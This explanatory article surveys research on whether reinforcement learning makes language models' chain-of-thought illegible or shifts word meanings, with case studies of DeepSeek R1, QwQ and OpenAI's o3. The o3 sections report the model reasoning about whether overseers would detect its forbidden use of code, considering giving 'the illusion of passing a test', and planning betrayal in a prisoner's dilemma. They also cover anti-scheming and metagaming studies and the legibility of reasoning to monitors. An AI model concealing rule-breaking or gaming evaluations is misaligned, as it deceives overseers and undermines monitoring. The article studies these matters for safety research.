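The model's behaviour may still change a lot, and its text may become illegible. Suppose that a strange token has a probability of 0.001 at each step, and that training raises one number in the network, which adds 5 to the token's score. Its probability rises to about 0.13, so a text of 1,000 tokens would contain it about 130 times instead of about once.

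Conversely, thousands of weights can change without affecting any output, as when two neurons swap places. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed.

A better reason to expect modest changes is that the rewards carry little information. A reward that only marks an attempt right or wrong provides at most one bit. The school maths experiment used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set, so the rewards could supply at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. That is very little compared with what a model learns in pretraining, so the rewards are unlikely to have taught the model a large body of new knowledge.

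But a few bits of reward information can be enough to choose between things a model can already do. Picking one of a thousand writing styles takes about ten bits. If one of those styles is a jumble of languages and code that happens to go with right answers, the rewards contain more than enough information to select it. Judging by the number of bits, training probably selected the style rather than building it, but that doesn't determine whether anyone can read it.

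### Whether training only reweights

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning ever does more than make a model favor solutions it could already produce. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their base models. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt at a problem, but with hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and often solved more problems. On this view, reinforcement learning makes good solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and the model may lose some rare ones.

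This fits both the formula and Gan and Isola's finding that noisy copies of a model can rival reinforcement learning if they vote. But counting a problem as solved when any one of many attempts gives the right answer can be misleading. Every answer in the AIME, a mathematics competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and mostly found valid reasoning, which reduces this worry but doesn't rule out lucky guesses on every problem.

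The main reply came from Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, in a 2025 paper called *ProRL*. They trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles, and reported that it solved some problems that the base model got wrong on every attempt. Their graphs stop at 256 attempts, so the base model might have succeeded with more. Zhu and colleagues found that this long training had changed 62 per cent of the weights, compared with 46 to 55 per cent in three other runs from the same starting model. That difference doesn't show whether the training produced new abilities.

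The two sides may be describing the same change. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right one time in five. It completes the whole solution about once in ten million attempts. If training raises the chance at each step to 95 per cent, the model succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. You could call this reweighting, because each correct step was already fairly likely, or a new ability, because the base model would never in practice have produced the whole solution.

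In theory, training with the KL objective always reweights the starting model. A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so every possible text, including any text in a private language, has some chance of appearing before training. Even if Yue and colleagues are right about all the problems they tested, trained models might therefore still write text we wouldn't recognise from the base model. To rule that out, we would also need to know that strange text was rare at each step and that nothing in training favoured it.

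### Selecting a character

If training selects from what a model can already do, it may select a character as well as a style of solution. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, because predicting a story or a forum thread requires some idea of who is writing. Later training then refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. Learning to give a certain response makes the model more like the sort of character who would give it.

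This explains some otherwise puzzling results. In one study, researchers trained a model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code, and it began to express a wish to harm people. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the prompts asked for insecure code. A person who plants security holes without being asked is probably malicious, but someone asked to write them may just be helping.

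The reasoning resembles an update on evidence. Suppose the model initially treats the assistant as a careful engineer with probability 0.99 and as a saboteur with probability 0.01. The engineer writes insecure code 1 per cent of the time and the saboteur 50 per cent. After one insecure program, the probability of the saboteur is about a third. After two, it is 96 per cent. Like the KL formula, the calculation multiplies an old probability by a factor and rescales it. It shows how narrow training could cause a large change in behaviour without creating anything new.

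Marks and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model usually also works on the finished assistant, so many of the same features survive. This is encouraging for understanding the assistant through human concepts. But they warn that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. Researchers would then find mostly familiar features even if there were many unfamiliar ones.

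Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether their account predicts anything about private languages in the chain of thought, because they don't know how the model treats that text. If the model treats it as what the assistant is thinking, it should stay legible, because the characters in human writing think in words. If the model treats it as working space for producing the assistant's answer, that reason doesn't apply.

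They also explain behaviour that no character would show, such as following a string of nonsense. They suggest that the model is still trying to play the assistant but plays it badly. That may be true, but if any strange text can be explained as bad acting, the explanation doesn't rule much out. It would be more informative if we could use it to predict which kinds of training make models write gibberish.

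### Gibberish that earned a reward

Meta's programming model provides direct evidence that reinforcement learning can make gibberish more common. According to *CWM*, gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in training. Later it can increase again, because some attempts that contain it succeed and training reinforces them. This happened especially in software engineering tasks, where the model can take up to 128 turns and the text can reach 131,000 tokens.

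Such long attempts can easily produce spandrels, in 1a3orn's sense, because a single reward covers everything the model wrote. But the report doesn't show that the gibberish was useless, because the team removed the problem instead of studying what the gibberish did.

They stopped the increase by filtering out any attempt containing a token that was both rare in general and very unlikely at that point. A token counted as rare if its place was beyond 100,000 in the vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which lists the more common ones first, and as very unlikely if its probability was below about one in a million.

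The filter catches only one kind of gibberish. It would miss ordinary English words that a model repeats with high confidence, as o3 does with "illusions". It would also miss a rare token that training had already made probable, which is a good reason to start filtering early.

The team had left out the KL penalty and training on human preferences, both of which might have kept the text readable. But a third of the data in this stage came from ordinary supervised examples, which should have helped by pulling the model back towards normal text. Their report describes no comparison run with the penalty, so we can't tell whether it would have prevented the gibberish.

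### Training at a high temperature

Small experiments can vary such conditions one at a time. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes a project from the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. The researchers used models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They trained the models further on maths problems while trying to make their reasoning unreadable.

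The most effective method was to raise the *sampling temperature*, which makes unlikely tokens more common. At temperature T, the program raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that one sensible token has a probability of 0.999 and 100,000 junk tokens share the remaining 0.001 equally. The junk tokens' total share rises to 7 per cent at a temperature of 1.3 and to 32 per cent at 1.5.

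Gibberish was rare in the KL example because the text came from the model's normal distribution. At high temperature, the text that gets rewarded during training comes from a flatter distribution with far more gibberish in it.

In several runs at a temperature of 1.5, with a small extra reward for unpredictable text, accuracy on school maths problems held steady or rose while the text filled with strange tokens. One problem asked how many weeks Carrie must babysit to afford an $800 phone if she trades in her old one for $240 and earns $80 a week. The model worked out that she needs $560, which would take seven weeks to earn. Between those steps it wrote fragments of Korean, Arabic and Thai, along with names from computer code. At a temperature of 1.3, or without the extra reward, the researchers saw few or no strange tokens.

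The strange output could also persist after the temperature was lowered. The researchers trained the smaller model on about 64,000 problems from a harder collection at a temperature of 1.5, then had it answer at the normal setting of 1. It still produced occasional nonsense, but it also still answered correctly. Most of the nonsense replaced words that carried little information, such as the opening of "I need to find the total". Some of the same odd tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in separate runs, so the choice wasn't purely random.

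In another experiment, the researchers made β negative, which rewards the model for moving away from its starting point. Often the models still solved the problem in plain English, then added a long string of junk rather than developing a new way of writing. In one case the junk was the characters "!$" repeated hundreds of times. Adding junk was the easiest way to earn the extra reward without losing the reward for a correct answer. When the researchers lowered the temperature to 0.3, the output of models with a negative β often stayed fully readable.

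They also tried to make models compress their reasoning by rewarding them for keeping to a set length. In one long run with a limit of 50 tokens, the model mostly stopped calculating and padded its guesses to exactly 50 tokens. In another, where the limit shrank gradually, accuracy fell from a peak of 80 per cent to 47 per cent. None of these runs produced text that was short, unreadable and still useful. One commenter reported that another small model drifted into rambling nonsense when the reward pushed it to write more than it otherwise would, but the commenter had deleted the logs.

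The researchers concluded that the strange tokens did not help solve the problems, because they could find all the necessary steps in the readable parts. This is plausible for problems as easy as Carrie's, but they based it on reading transcripts and did not test it by removing the tokens. They also asked the models what the tokens meant and got no sensible answer. This is weak evidence that the tokens were useless, since the model that adds by rotation couldn't describe its own method either.

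Another commenter expects models to start using such tokens if training continues, because the tokens are already there and any use would be better than none. That would be the progression 1a3orn describes, from a spandrel to part of an efficient way of reasoning, and these runs may have been too short for it to appear.

The researchers suggest a better test: training one copy of the starting model on the strange transcripts as they are, and another on the same transcripts with the gibberish deleted. Neither copy would have to continue from text with unfamiliar gaps, which is the usual problem with removing words. If the first copy did clearly better, the gibberish would be contributing something. To find out whether it contributed content or only extra computation, you would need a third copy, trained on transcripts with other gibberish of the same length.

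## DeepSeek's reasoning models and the text nobody could read

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model with about 670 billion weights that learned to reason purely by outcome-based reinforcement learning. Developers usually show a model worked examples of good reasoning first. DeepSeek skipped that step because its researchers suspected that human examples would stop the model from finding better ways to reason. R1-Zero is therefore a good test of whether reinforcement learning alone makes reasoning unreadable.

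### What DeepSeek reported

The researchers started from a base model called V3-Base and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the project, the model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between a pair of tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. The model's score on the AIME competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

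Some of what the model learned to write was readable. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first and became frequent only after about 8,000 steps. The model wrote "wait" when it broke off a solution to try again, as a person would.

But the researchers also reported that the chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. An earlier version of their paper, quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), describes R1-Zero's content as "often not suitable for reading". The researchers attribute the mixing to V3-Base, which had learned from text in several languages, especially those two. The model could already switch languages, and the reward didn't favor using only one. Mixed text isn't gibberish, though, since a reader who knows both languages may be able to follow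 it.

R1-Zero's training did include a KL penalty, but the settings suggest why it didn't prevent this. The researchers set the penalty's weight, β, to just 0.001, and every 400 steps they replaced the comparison model with the latest version of R1-Zero. Training lasted 10,400 steps, so the penalty compared R1-Zero with the original base model only for the first 400. After that, it could slow further drift but couldn't pull the model back to its starting point.

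For the next model, R1, the researchers began with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. During reinforcement learning they also added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

A chain of thought with 50 Chinese words among 1,000 would get a reward of 0.95, while one entirely in English would get 1. To find out whether this reward hurt performance, DeepSeek trained a smaller model, with 7 billion weights, both with and without it. The model had already learned to reason from the same kind of examples as R1. The reward kept its language consistent, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. Maths scores were about the same with the reward, and programming scores were slightly lower.

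DeepSeek calls this a slight degradation and measured it only on the small model. The degradation doesn't show that the mixed text expressed something English couldn't, since a bilingual mathematician who had to keep all her notes in one language might also work a little less well. R1 itself scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, slightly more than R1-Zero, although the two models' training also differed in other ways.

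The reward also measures only which language the words belong to, so "Illusions illusions marinade" would earn the full reward as English. Even with the reward, R1 still mixed languages occasionally, which a Nature Asia (2025) press release about the paper's publication in Nature lists among the model's remaining limitations.

### Gibberish in fourteen models

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, October 2025) suggested that R1 had a much worse problem than a few stray Chinese words. Jose gave 14 models graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond set. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3, and six versions of Claude. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the chains of thought for illegibility in chunks of about 5,000 characters, with higher scores for text that was harder to follow. R1 averaged 4.30.

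Every reasoning model tested except Claude sometimes wrote illegible text, and always returned to normal language afterwards. V3, the model from which R1 and R1-Zero were trained, almost never wrote illegible text, so Jose suspected that reinforcement learning caused it.

For one question, R1 had to work out how many products a certain reaction of bromobenzene could have. It started in plain English, which scored 1. Later, in a passage that scored 5, it wrote "benz Sibelius" instead of the chemical name "benzyne". By the end it was writing "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one", which scored 8, and the answer 2 appeared among the unrelated words.

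Jose considered three hypotheses:

- Training was unstable, and the gibberish is a meaningless by-product.
- The gibberish is *vestigial reasoning*. Its words contribute nothing by their meaning, but writing them still sets off useful computation in the network.
- The model has learned to compress its reasoning, or to reason in alien concepts that don't translate easily into human language. Jose called this complex steganography, after the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking material.

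Jose tested these explanations on QwQ. In one experiment he cut off each chain of thought where the illegibility score first reached 6, gave QwQ only the part before the cut and made it answer immediately. He reported that QwQ then gave 36 per cent more incorrect answers. He concluded that the illegible parts were useful to the model, which counts against the view that they are a meaningless by-product.

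In the other experiment, QwQ answered every question 100 times, and Jose checked whether its more legible attempts at a question were more often right. They were on some questions, but on others they were right less often. The average correlation was 0.061, and a correlation of that size explains less than half a per cent of the variation in success. Jose argued that if QwQ had invented a better way to think than English, its illegible attempts should have done better. He also noted that Claude performed very well with legible reasoning, although it may have had less reinforcement learning of this kind. He therefore favoured vestigial reasoning, and expected that developers could make models legible again with little downside.

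### What else the cut removed

The cutting experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the one Jose drew. In the comments on his post, a reader imagined a model adding 43, 29, 86 and 12. It adds 43 and 29 to get 72, writes "marinade marinade", adds 86 to get 158, writes "marinade" several more times, and adds 12 to get 170. Cutting the text at the first "marinade" also removes the later additions, so the model will probably get the sum wrong even though "marinade" did nothing.

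Jose repeated the experiment with chunks of 500 characters instead of 5,000 and got similar results. Smaller chunks remove less of the readable text just before the gibberish starts, but everything after the cut is still lost. He had tried letting QwQ continue reasoning from the cut, but it often wrote at least as much again.

A model may also do worse simply because the shortened text is unlike anything it saw in training. Caleb Biddulph described an experiment with a model that had learned to judge loan applications in a biased way. When Biddulph made it answer without its usual reasoning, its score fell from 99.5 to 81.3 per cent. Biddulph thinks the unfamiliar format caused the drop. Biddulph also objects to calling "vestigial reasoning" useful, having coined the term for text that does nothing for the trained model.

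The commenter who imagined the addition proposed deleting only the nonsense words, then training the model on the edited text to adapt it to their absence. They were 90 per cent confident that this would reduce performance by no more than 3 per cent. Jose never ran the experiment, but he expected a bigger loss, at least for text as strange as o3's, because even good models have trouble identifying which odd words matter. When he asked a version of Claude to explain one of the passages, its reply was only that it was confused.

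The near-zero correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks. People who take painkillers may be in as much pain as people who don't, even if the painkillers work, because people take them when they hurt. QwQ might similarly write more gibberish on attempts that are already going badly. The gibberish could then help even if those attempts succeed no more often than the others.

### The same model from another host

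A more basic problem concerned R1. Its weights are public, so any company with enough hardware can run it and sell access. Jose used OpenRouter, which passes requests to such companies, and all his requests in the main R1 experiment went to one called Targon.

The blogger nostalgebraist had used R1 a great deal and found its reasoning fluent even on long, hard problems. Badly configured copies were different. They would lapse into what nostalgebraist called "token soup", which looks as if somebody had picked each token at random from the vocabulary. Jose's examples looked like that too. Nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, therefore ran Jose's code again on the same 100 questions, with three attempts at each and the same judge, but with a host called Novita:

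| R1's results | Targon (Jose) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

None of Novita's responses scored above 5. The gap in incorrect answers is also unlikely to be due to chance, given about 300 responses from each host.

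The difference was largest on the questions that produced gibberish. On questions where Targon's responses averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78 per cent of its answers were wrong, compared with 48 per cent of Novita's. This comparison is a little unfair, because it selects questions on which Targon happened to do badly. But if the gibberish had been a superior way of thinking, R1 should have done worse on these questions without it.

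Nobody has identified the fault. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts rounded the weights to the same 8-bit format, so rounding probably isn't the cause. The sampling temperature may be. DeepSeek lowered it from 1 to 0.7 in R1's last stage of training because it found that higher temperatures led to incoherent text. The small models in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* were also especially likely to produce nonsensical tokens when trained at high temperatures.

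A faulty installation might still explain the gibberish, even though Jose found that R1 always returned to normal language for its answers, because a small fault would mostly affect long texts. Suppose it inserts one junk token in every 10,000. A chain of thought of 5,000 tokens then has a 39 per cent chance of containing junk, while an answer of 200 tokens has a 2 per cent chance. The junk also becomes part of the text the model has to continue, so more may follow, which would fit Jose's finding that chains of thought get worse towards the end. It's still odd that R1 recovered so completely, because the text it was continuing still contained the gibberish when it began its answer.

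We also can't compare either host's copy with an official one, because DeepSeek no longer offers R1. The best evidence that Targon's copy was the faulty one is that it gave worse answers.

People had asked whether R1's gibberish meant nothing or meant something we couldn't read. Both explanations depend on the text having come from the model DeepSeek trained, working as intended. If the installation was faulty, we can learn little from the gibberish about reinforcement learning and nothing about the limits of human understanding. Jose had noticed that some hosts returned readable reasoning. He excluded them because they were labelled as running a more heavily rounded version of R1, so the readable text looked like the output of a damaged copy. Comparing accuracy would have been a better way to choose between hosts.

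Jose replied that he found the rerun pretty convincing and that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions. He wrote that he should have tested the hosts' performance instead of relying on their labels. He still thinks his results suggest that models get some use out of illegible reasoning. He also thinks the choice of host affects the Qwen results less, though he isn't confident of that. Nostalgebraist reran only R1. Jose points out that gibberish could help a model more than no reasoning would, even if readable reasoning would help it most. Nostalgebraist accepts that the rerun didn't test this.

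A faulty host can't explain everything in this section either. DeepSeek's researchers saw R1-Zero mix languages when they ran it on their own computers, and in their small model the mixing increased steadily during training. Meta's team also saw gibberish become more common as it trained its programming model. So reinforcement learning can make text less readable, but R1's garbled text is no longer good evidence of how unreadable it can become.

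### Judging legibility by machine

The same judge scored both hosts, so a bad judge is unlikely to explain the gap between them. But the judge's quality does affect what a score of 4 or 5 means. Three of Novita's responses scored 5, and GPT-4o's explanation for one was that it contained "complex chemical notation" that might confuse readers who didn't know it, though a chemist would have no trouble with it. Jose had also heard complaints that the judge gave high scores to text that was legible but hard to follow, but he thought this was less serious than the problem with the host.

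*What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a post from April 2026, describes how hard it is to reproduce illegible reasoning in open models and the limits of using a language model to detect it. Its author explained in a comment to Jose that different judges gave inconsistent scores and seemed to penalise Chinese words that made sense in context. The author thinks such scores are good enough to pick out passages worth reading, but may be too imprecise to show whether illegible text helps a model.

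The same author had QwQ answer several times from complete chains of thought. Less legible chains led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after the author accounted for length, so the result does not show that the gibberish was useful. Length could also help explain Jose's finding that reasoning becomes less legible on harder questions, since harder questions probably take more text and the later parts are the least legible.

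Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) tried to define legibility more carefully in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They use a language model as a judge to separately score legibility, meaning whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, meaning whether it includes everything a person would need to reach the same result. They tested the judge on chains of thought they had deliberately damaged, then found that several leading models scored well. This check is useful, but a judge that detects deliberate damage may still misclassify unfamiliar chemistry as nonsense.

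You can measure legibility without a judge by testing whether another reader can use the text. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models. They cut each one off at many points, gave the beginning to a much weaker model and recorded whether it could finish the problem. A later version of R1 ranked third of the 12. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, ranked near the bottom, perhaps because it writes concisely and leaves out steps that a weaker reader needs.

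R1's high rank is evidence against the idea that its reasoning is usually gibberish. But Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all the large models had solved. That would leave out many responses like Targon's 60 least legible, 42 of which ended in a wrong answer. The readers were also language models, which might be able to use text that people can't follow.

### Shorthand that saves no tokens

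The writing of a later DeepSeek model, V3.2, looks more like the start of a new language. The LessWrong post that traced 也不知到 to a typing error examined the model's reasoning on logic puzzles about ordering events named after animals. The model began in fairly complete sentences but later dropped words such as "is" and "are", left out the spaces after commas and shortened the animals' names. It also occasionally used a Chinese word, such as 至少 ("at least").

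DeepSeek trained V3.2 with a length penalty, which gives a longer chain of thought a slightly lower reward, but the model's abbreviations don't seem to save tokens. "Fish" is one token and "Fs" is two, "Dg" takes more tokens than "Dog", and "Cat" and "Ct" take one each. One passage came to 92 tokens with abbreviated names and 89 with the names written out. These counts are evidence against the obvious explanation that the model was inventing a compressed language to save tokens.

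The abbreviations make sense if the model learned them from people's notes. People leave out letters to save effort when writing by hand or typing quickly, regardless of how a language model's software would split the result into tokens. The Chinese typing error also suggests that the model learned from human writing, since a model doesn't use a keyboard.

The token counts come from one passage, and the rest of the shorthand may well save tokens. Each omitted "is" probably saves one. The length penalty could therefore have led the model to favour a hurried human style that was shorter overall, even though some of its abbreviations saved no tokens. That would fit the view that reinforcement learning mostly selects from what a model has already learned. A person can still read the result with a little practice.

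The same post's author read hundreds of chains of thought from V3.2 and other open models and found human shorthand rather than a new language. But semantic drift would be harder to spot by reading, because a model could keep writing ordinary English words, with no odd abbreviations or typing errors, while gradually using some of them to mean something else.

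## The odd vocabulary of OpenAI's o3

OpenAI's o3 seems to have done this with at least a few words. It also used some ordinary English words far more often than people do. OpenAI shows users only a summary of a model's chain of thought, so outsiders know the original text mainly from published excerpts.

Some of those excerpts are easy to decipher. In a test that OpenAI published, o3 was instructed not to use code for its calculations, and it wrote this about whether anyone would notice if it did: "They can inspect vantage of conversation—they will know because I'm executing code". Without "vantage of", the sentence still means that somebody can read the conversation and will see the code.

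Others are not. While answering a chemistry question about a ring-shaped molecule for nostalgebraist, o3 wrote, "But the exam disclaim; Myself vantage illusions parted." The sentence has no apparent connection with the question.

### How often the words appear

In September 2025 researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They looked for unusual words by comparing o3's chains of thought with web text collected in 2017, before language models wrote much of the web. On GPQA, the set of science questions that Jose also used, "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common as in the web text. If a word appears once in every ten million words of web text, 60,000 times that rate is six in every thousand.

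A high ratio isn't necessarily strange, since a chemist's notes would use "enolate" far more often than the web does. But chemists have no special need for "overshadow", and the researchers could also track the same words through training. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, who led the study, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* (2026) that the odd words began at about the rate found in web text and became hugely more common during capabilities training, the reinforcement learning meant to make the model better at solving problems. This rise would be just as striking if web text were a poor standard of comparison.

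Schoen adds that, after adjusting for the amount of reasoning, the words were even more common on GPQA than on alignment tests, which check whether a model lies or breaks rules. That counts against the idea that the words are mainly a code for discussing tests and deception, since a model has little reason to discuss either when answering a chemistry question.

The rates also varied from test to test, with some transcripts full of "illusions" and others of "marinade". One reader counted 114 uses of "marinade" in the published transcripts of a single test, 100 of them in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". So the model wasn't picking these words independently at random, though a model stuck in a loop would also repeat a fixed phrase.

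1a3orn suspected that the published excerpts were one-in-a-thousand oddities, but withdrew that objection after seeing the figures. 1a3orn still thinks the choice of excerpts could mislead, because most come from tests of honesty. If "overshadow" also appeared throughout easy arithmetic, it would look more like filler.

### What the words mean

Schoen's impression is that the words make sense in about a third of their uses. These tend to be the uses closest to normal English. In one transcript, for example, the developer's instruction "overshadows" the user's because it outranks it, so the word means "overrides". "Illusions" sometimes refers to a false appearance, as when the model considers giving the illusion of passing a test. "Disclaim illusions" tends to make more sense than "illusions" alone.

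Readers noticed that o3 changed some of the words to fit a sentence, writing "overshadows" and "disclaimers", but they found no such changes to "illusions" or "marinade". If o3 used "overshadow" purely as filler, there would be no reason for it to add the right ending. This evidence is limited because the tokenizer can split "overshadow" and "overshadows" into entirely different tokens, so the model could use one as filler and the other as a normal verb.

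Other words are easier to learn. "Redwood" comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, but the model seems to use it for almost anything to do with safety or testing. The word appeared about once in every 2,900 tokens in one test. "Let's craft" usually means that the model is about to write its answer.

"Myself" is harder to interpret. Schoen thinks it often means whatever is writing the chain of thought, as opposed to "ChatGPT", which gives the answer. The clearest cases come from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. In some transcripts the model expects "ChatGPT" to cooperate and concludes that "Myself" can betray it. Nostalgebraist had the same idea at first but came to doubt it, because in most passages "I" or "we" could replace "Myself" without changing the meaning.

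The best evidence that the use of particular words changed during training comes from Schoen and Nitishinskaya's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026). They tracked "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" through o3's capabilities training in five test scenarios, using a language model to judge what each use referred to. All four words were rare early on and became more common, and they increasingly referred to something outside the scenario. For example, a "watcher" early in training might be a part of the task that checks a result, but later it was more often whoever oversees or scores the model.

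Not all of these words may have changed meaning. The model wrote more about graders as training went on, so any word that can refer to a grader would have done so more often. "Reward" shows the same pattern, and it could have kept its ordinary meaning throughout. "Watchers" is a natural English word for people who watch. "Aggregator" is better evidence of semantic drift, because it ordinarily means something that collects things, not something that supervises.

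People can understand all of these words, but they can easily miss them. "Disclaim disclaim illusions" is obviously strange, whereas a sentence about watchers and a scoreboard looks normal. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found the less noticeable words only after reading many transcripts by hand. A search for "grader" or "evaluation" would have missed them.

Schoen and his colleagues at first hoped to write a dictionary with one meaning for each word, but they gave up because the meanings depend so much on context. No one has published an analysis of o3's activations at these words. Outsiders can't easily do one, because o3's weights are private and GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, doesn't use the vocabulary.

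### Asking o3 about its own words

A LessWrong user tried giving the words back to o3, inserting "disclaim marinade disclaim illusions" and similar phrases into a request for a sudoku puzzle. O3 didn't mention them, but it did remark on other random words the user inserted, including "glitch quantum glitch syntax". The user suggested that o3's odd words are meaningless padding that shifts the network's activations in some simple way.

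Another user failed to confirm this. When the same request included "glitch", o3's only comment was about using fewer starting digits for a "glitchy feel". The second user then replaced the odd words with rough synonyms, such as "renounce sauce renounce visions", and o3 again made only one brief, inaccurate comment. A glitch-themed sudoku is also a more plausible request than a disclaim-themed one, which might explain the first result. Neither user reported repeating the test enough times to average out chance, and both could see only summaries of the chain of thought, so o3 may have discussed the words in the part they couldn't see.

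Nostalgebraist asked o3 to think about "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim" until it had worked out what the phrase meant. The model treated the phrase as a puzzle. It looked for a message in the first letters, turned the length of each word into a letter, tried synonyms and shifted letters along the alphabet. Then it began to write the odd words itself, repeating one 14-word phrase 14 times, without connecting them to the phrase in the question.

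Nostalgebraist thinks this suggests that the words mean as little to o3 as they do to us. Schoen replies that a model might use a word while reasoning and still be unable to explain it when it appears in a question. The model that adds by rotation, but whose output describes carrying digits, shows that this can happen. But o3 was already writing its chain of thought when it failed to recognise its own phrase, so the difference between reading a question and reasoning doesn't fully explain the failure, although this evidence comes from a single transcript.

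### Where the loops came from

The drifting words and the repetitive loops in o3's strange language seem to have come from different stages of training, though people who discuss them often treat them as one problem.

OpenAI later released a few chains of thought that o3 produced after its capabilities training but before its safety training. They already contained "Myself", "Redwood" and other odd words, but loops such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer than in the finished model. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a post on LessWrong, also describes the loops as relatively infrequent before alignment training.

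Schoen concludes that the safety training caused most of the looping, which surprised him. OpenAI's safety training included supervised fine-tuning on example chains of thought, so it trained the reasoning text directly. The comparison rests on a few transcripts and doesn't show which part of the safety training was responsible.

If Schoen is right, the most famous examples of o3's gibberish are poor evidence about outcome-based reinforcement learning. The milder change in vocabulary is better evidence because it appeared before any safety training.

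### Whether drift is the normal result

Schoen argues that outcome-based training causes semantic drift unless something prevents it, because nothing in the reward corrects shifts in how a model uses words. He compares the result to his own hurried notes, whose shorthand evolved over time and which other people probably couldn't read. He doesn't claim that models are inventing a new language or that o3's writing style is the best way to reason. He also cites R1-Zero's mixed languages and the gibberish that Meta's training rewarded as signs that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI.

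1a3orn and nostalgebraist think o3 is an outlier, produced by OpenAI's training process. Nostalgebraist has read chains of thought from many other models, including Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, and finds all of them much closer to ordinary English. Some of these models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. On this view, a model that starts reinforcement learning with readable reasoning will probably keep it.

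1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained GPT-5 partly on o3's reasoning. If so, GPT-5's similar vocabulary comes from the same accident and shouldn't be counted as a second case. 1a3orn accepts that models may give words like "watchers" a slightly special meaning, but says bored nine-year-olds can invent more of a language than that in five minutes.

They don't agree about every model. In the comments on 1a3orn's post, Jose listed R1 and Grok 4 as other models with strange reasoning, and QwQ as a milder case, but nostalgebraist counts Grok among the readable models. R1 is now a doubtful example because a faulty host may have garbled its text.

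The other main disagreement is about Claude, whose reasoning is unusually easy to read. Nostalgebraist once took this as evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to damage legibility. But Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes incidents in which Anthropic's training accidentally put pressure on Claude's chain of thought. In some attempts, the system that assigned rewards could see the reasoning as well as the answer. Schoen thinks this could have kept Claude's reasoning readable, in which case Claude doesn't show how legible reasoning stays without such pressure. Redwood Research adds that later models could inherit some of the effects if developers begin by training them on reasoning from earlier models.

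Nostalgebraist answers that pressure on the text doesn't always make it more readable, since OpenAI's safety training seems to have made o3's text harder to read. Schoen considers imitating a set of examples a different kind of pressure from training with a grader that sees the reasoning. Imitation may have unexpected side effects, while the grader can reward text that looks good.

Nostalgebraist also objects that Schoen counts unreadable models as evidence for his view and attributes readable ones to pressure that nobody can observe. Schoen objects that his critics dismiss every unreadable model as a training mistake. Companies rarely publish enough about their training to settle either complaint, so both have some force.

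The evidence is mixed for models whose training is known to researchers. DeepSeek's small model mixed languages more and more until the researchers rewarded consistency, which supports Schoen, although mixing languages isn't the same as changing what words mean. The small models in the SPAR project produced few strange tokens unless the researchers raised the temperature or added unusual rewards, which supports his critics. The evidence for some drift in o3 is fairly good, but the evidence that drift is the normal result is much weaker. Someone could test whether drift is normal by training several open models with rewards only for correct answers, then checking at regular intervals how each model uses a few hundred common words.

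### OpenAI's later models

GPT-5 kept some of o3's vocabulary. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found many uses of "marinade" in GPT-5's reasoning and couldn't work out what the word meant. The model also developed a habit of ending sentences with a space and a quotation mark where a word should be.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, sometimes uses non-Latin scripts in its reasoning. According to its system card, Apollo Research found that these scripts made up 0.55 per cent of its reasoning tokens, compared with 0.016 per cent for GPT-5 and 0.012 per cent for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense as replacements for English ones, so a reader with a dictionary could follow many of them. They were also more common when the model was stuck in a loop. This count misses English words used in strange ways, such as "vantage", because they are still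 in the Latin alphabet.

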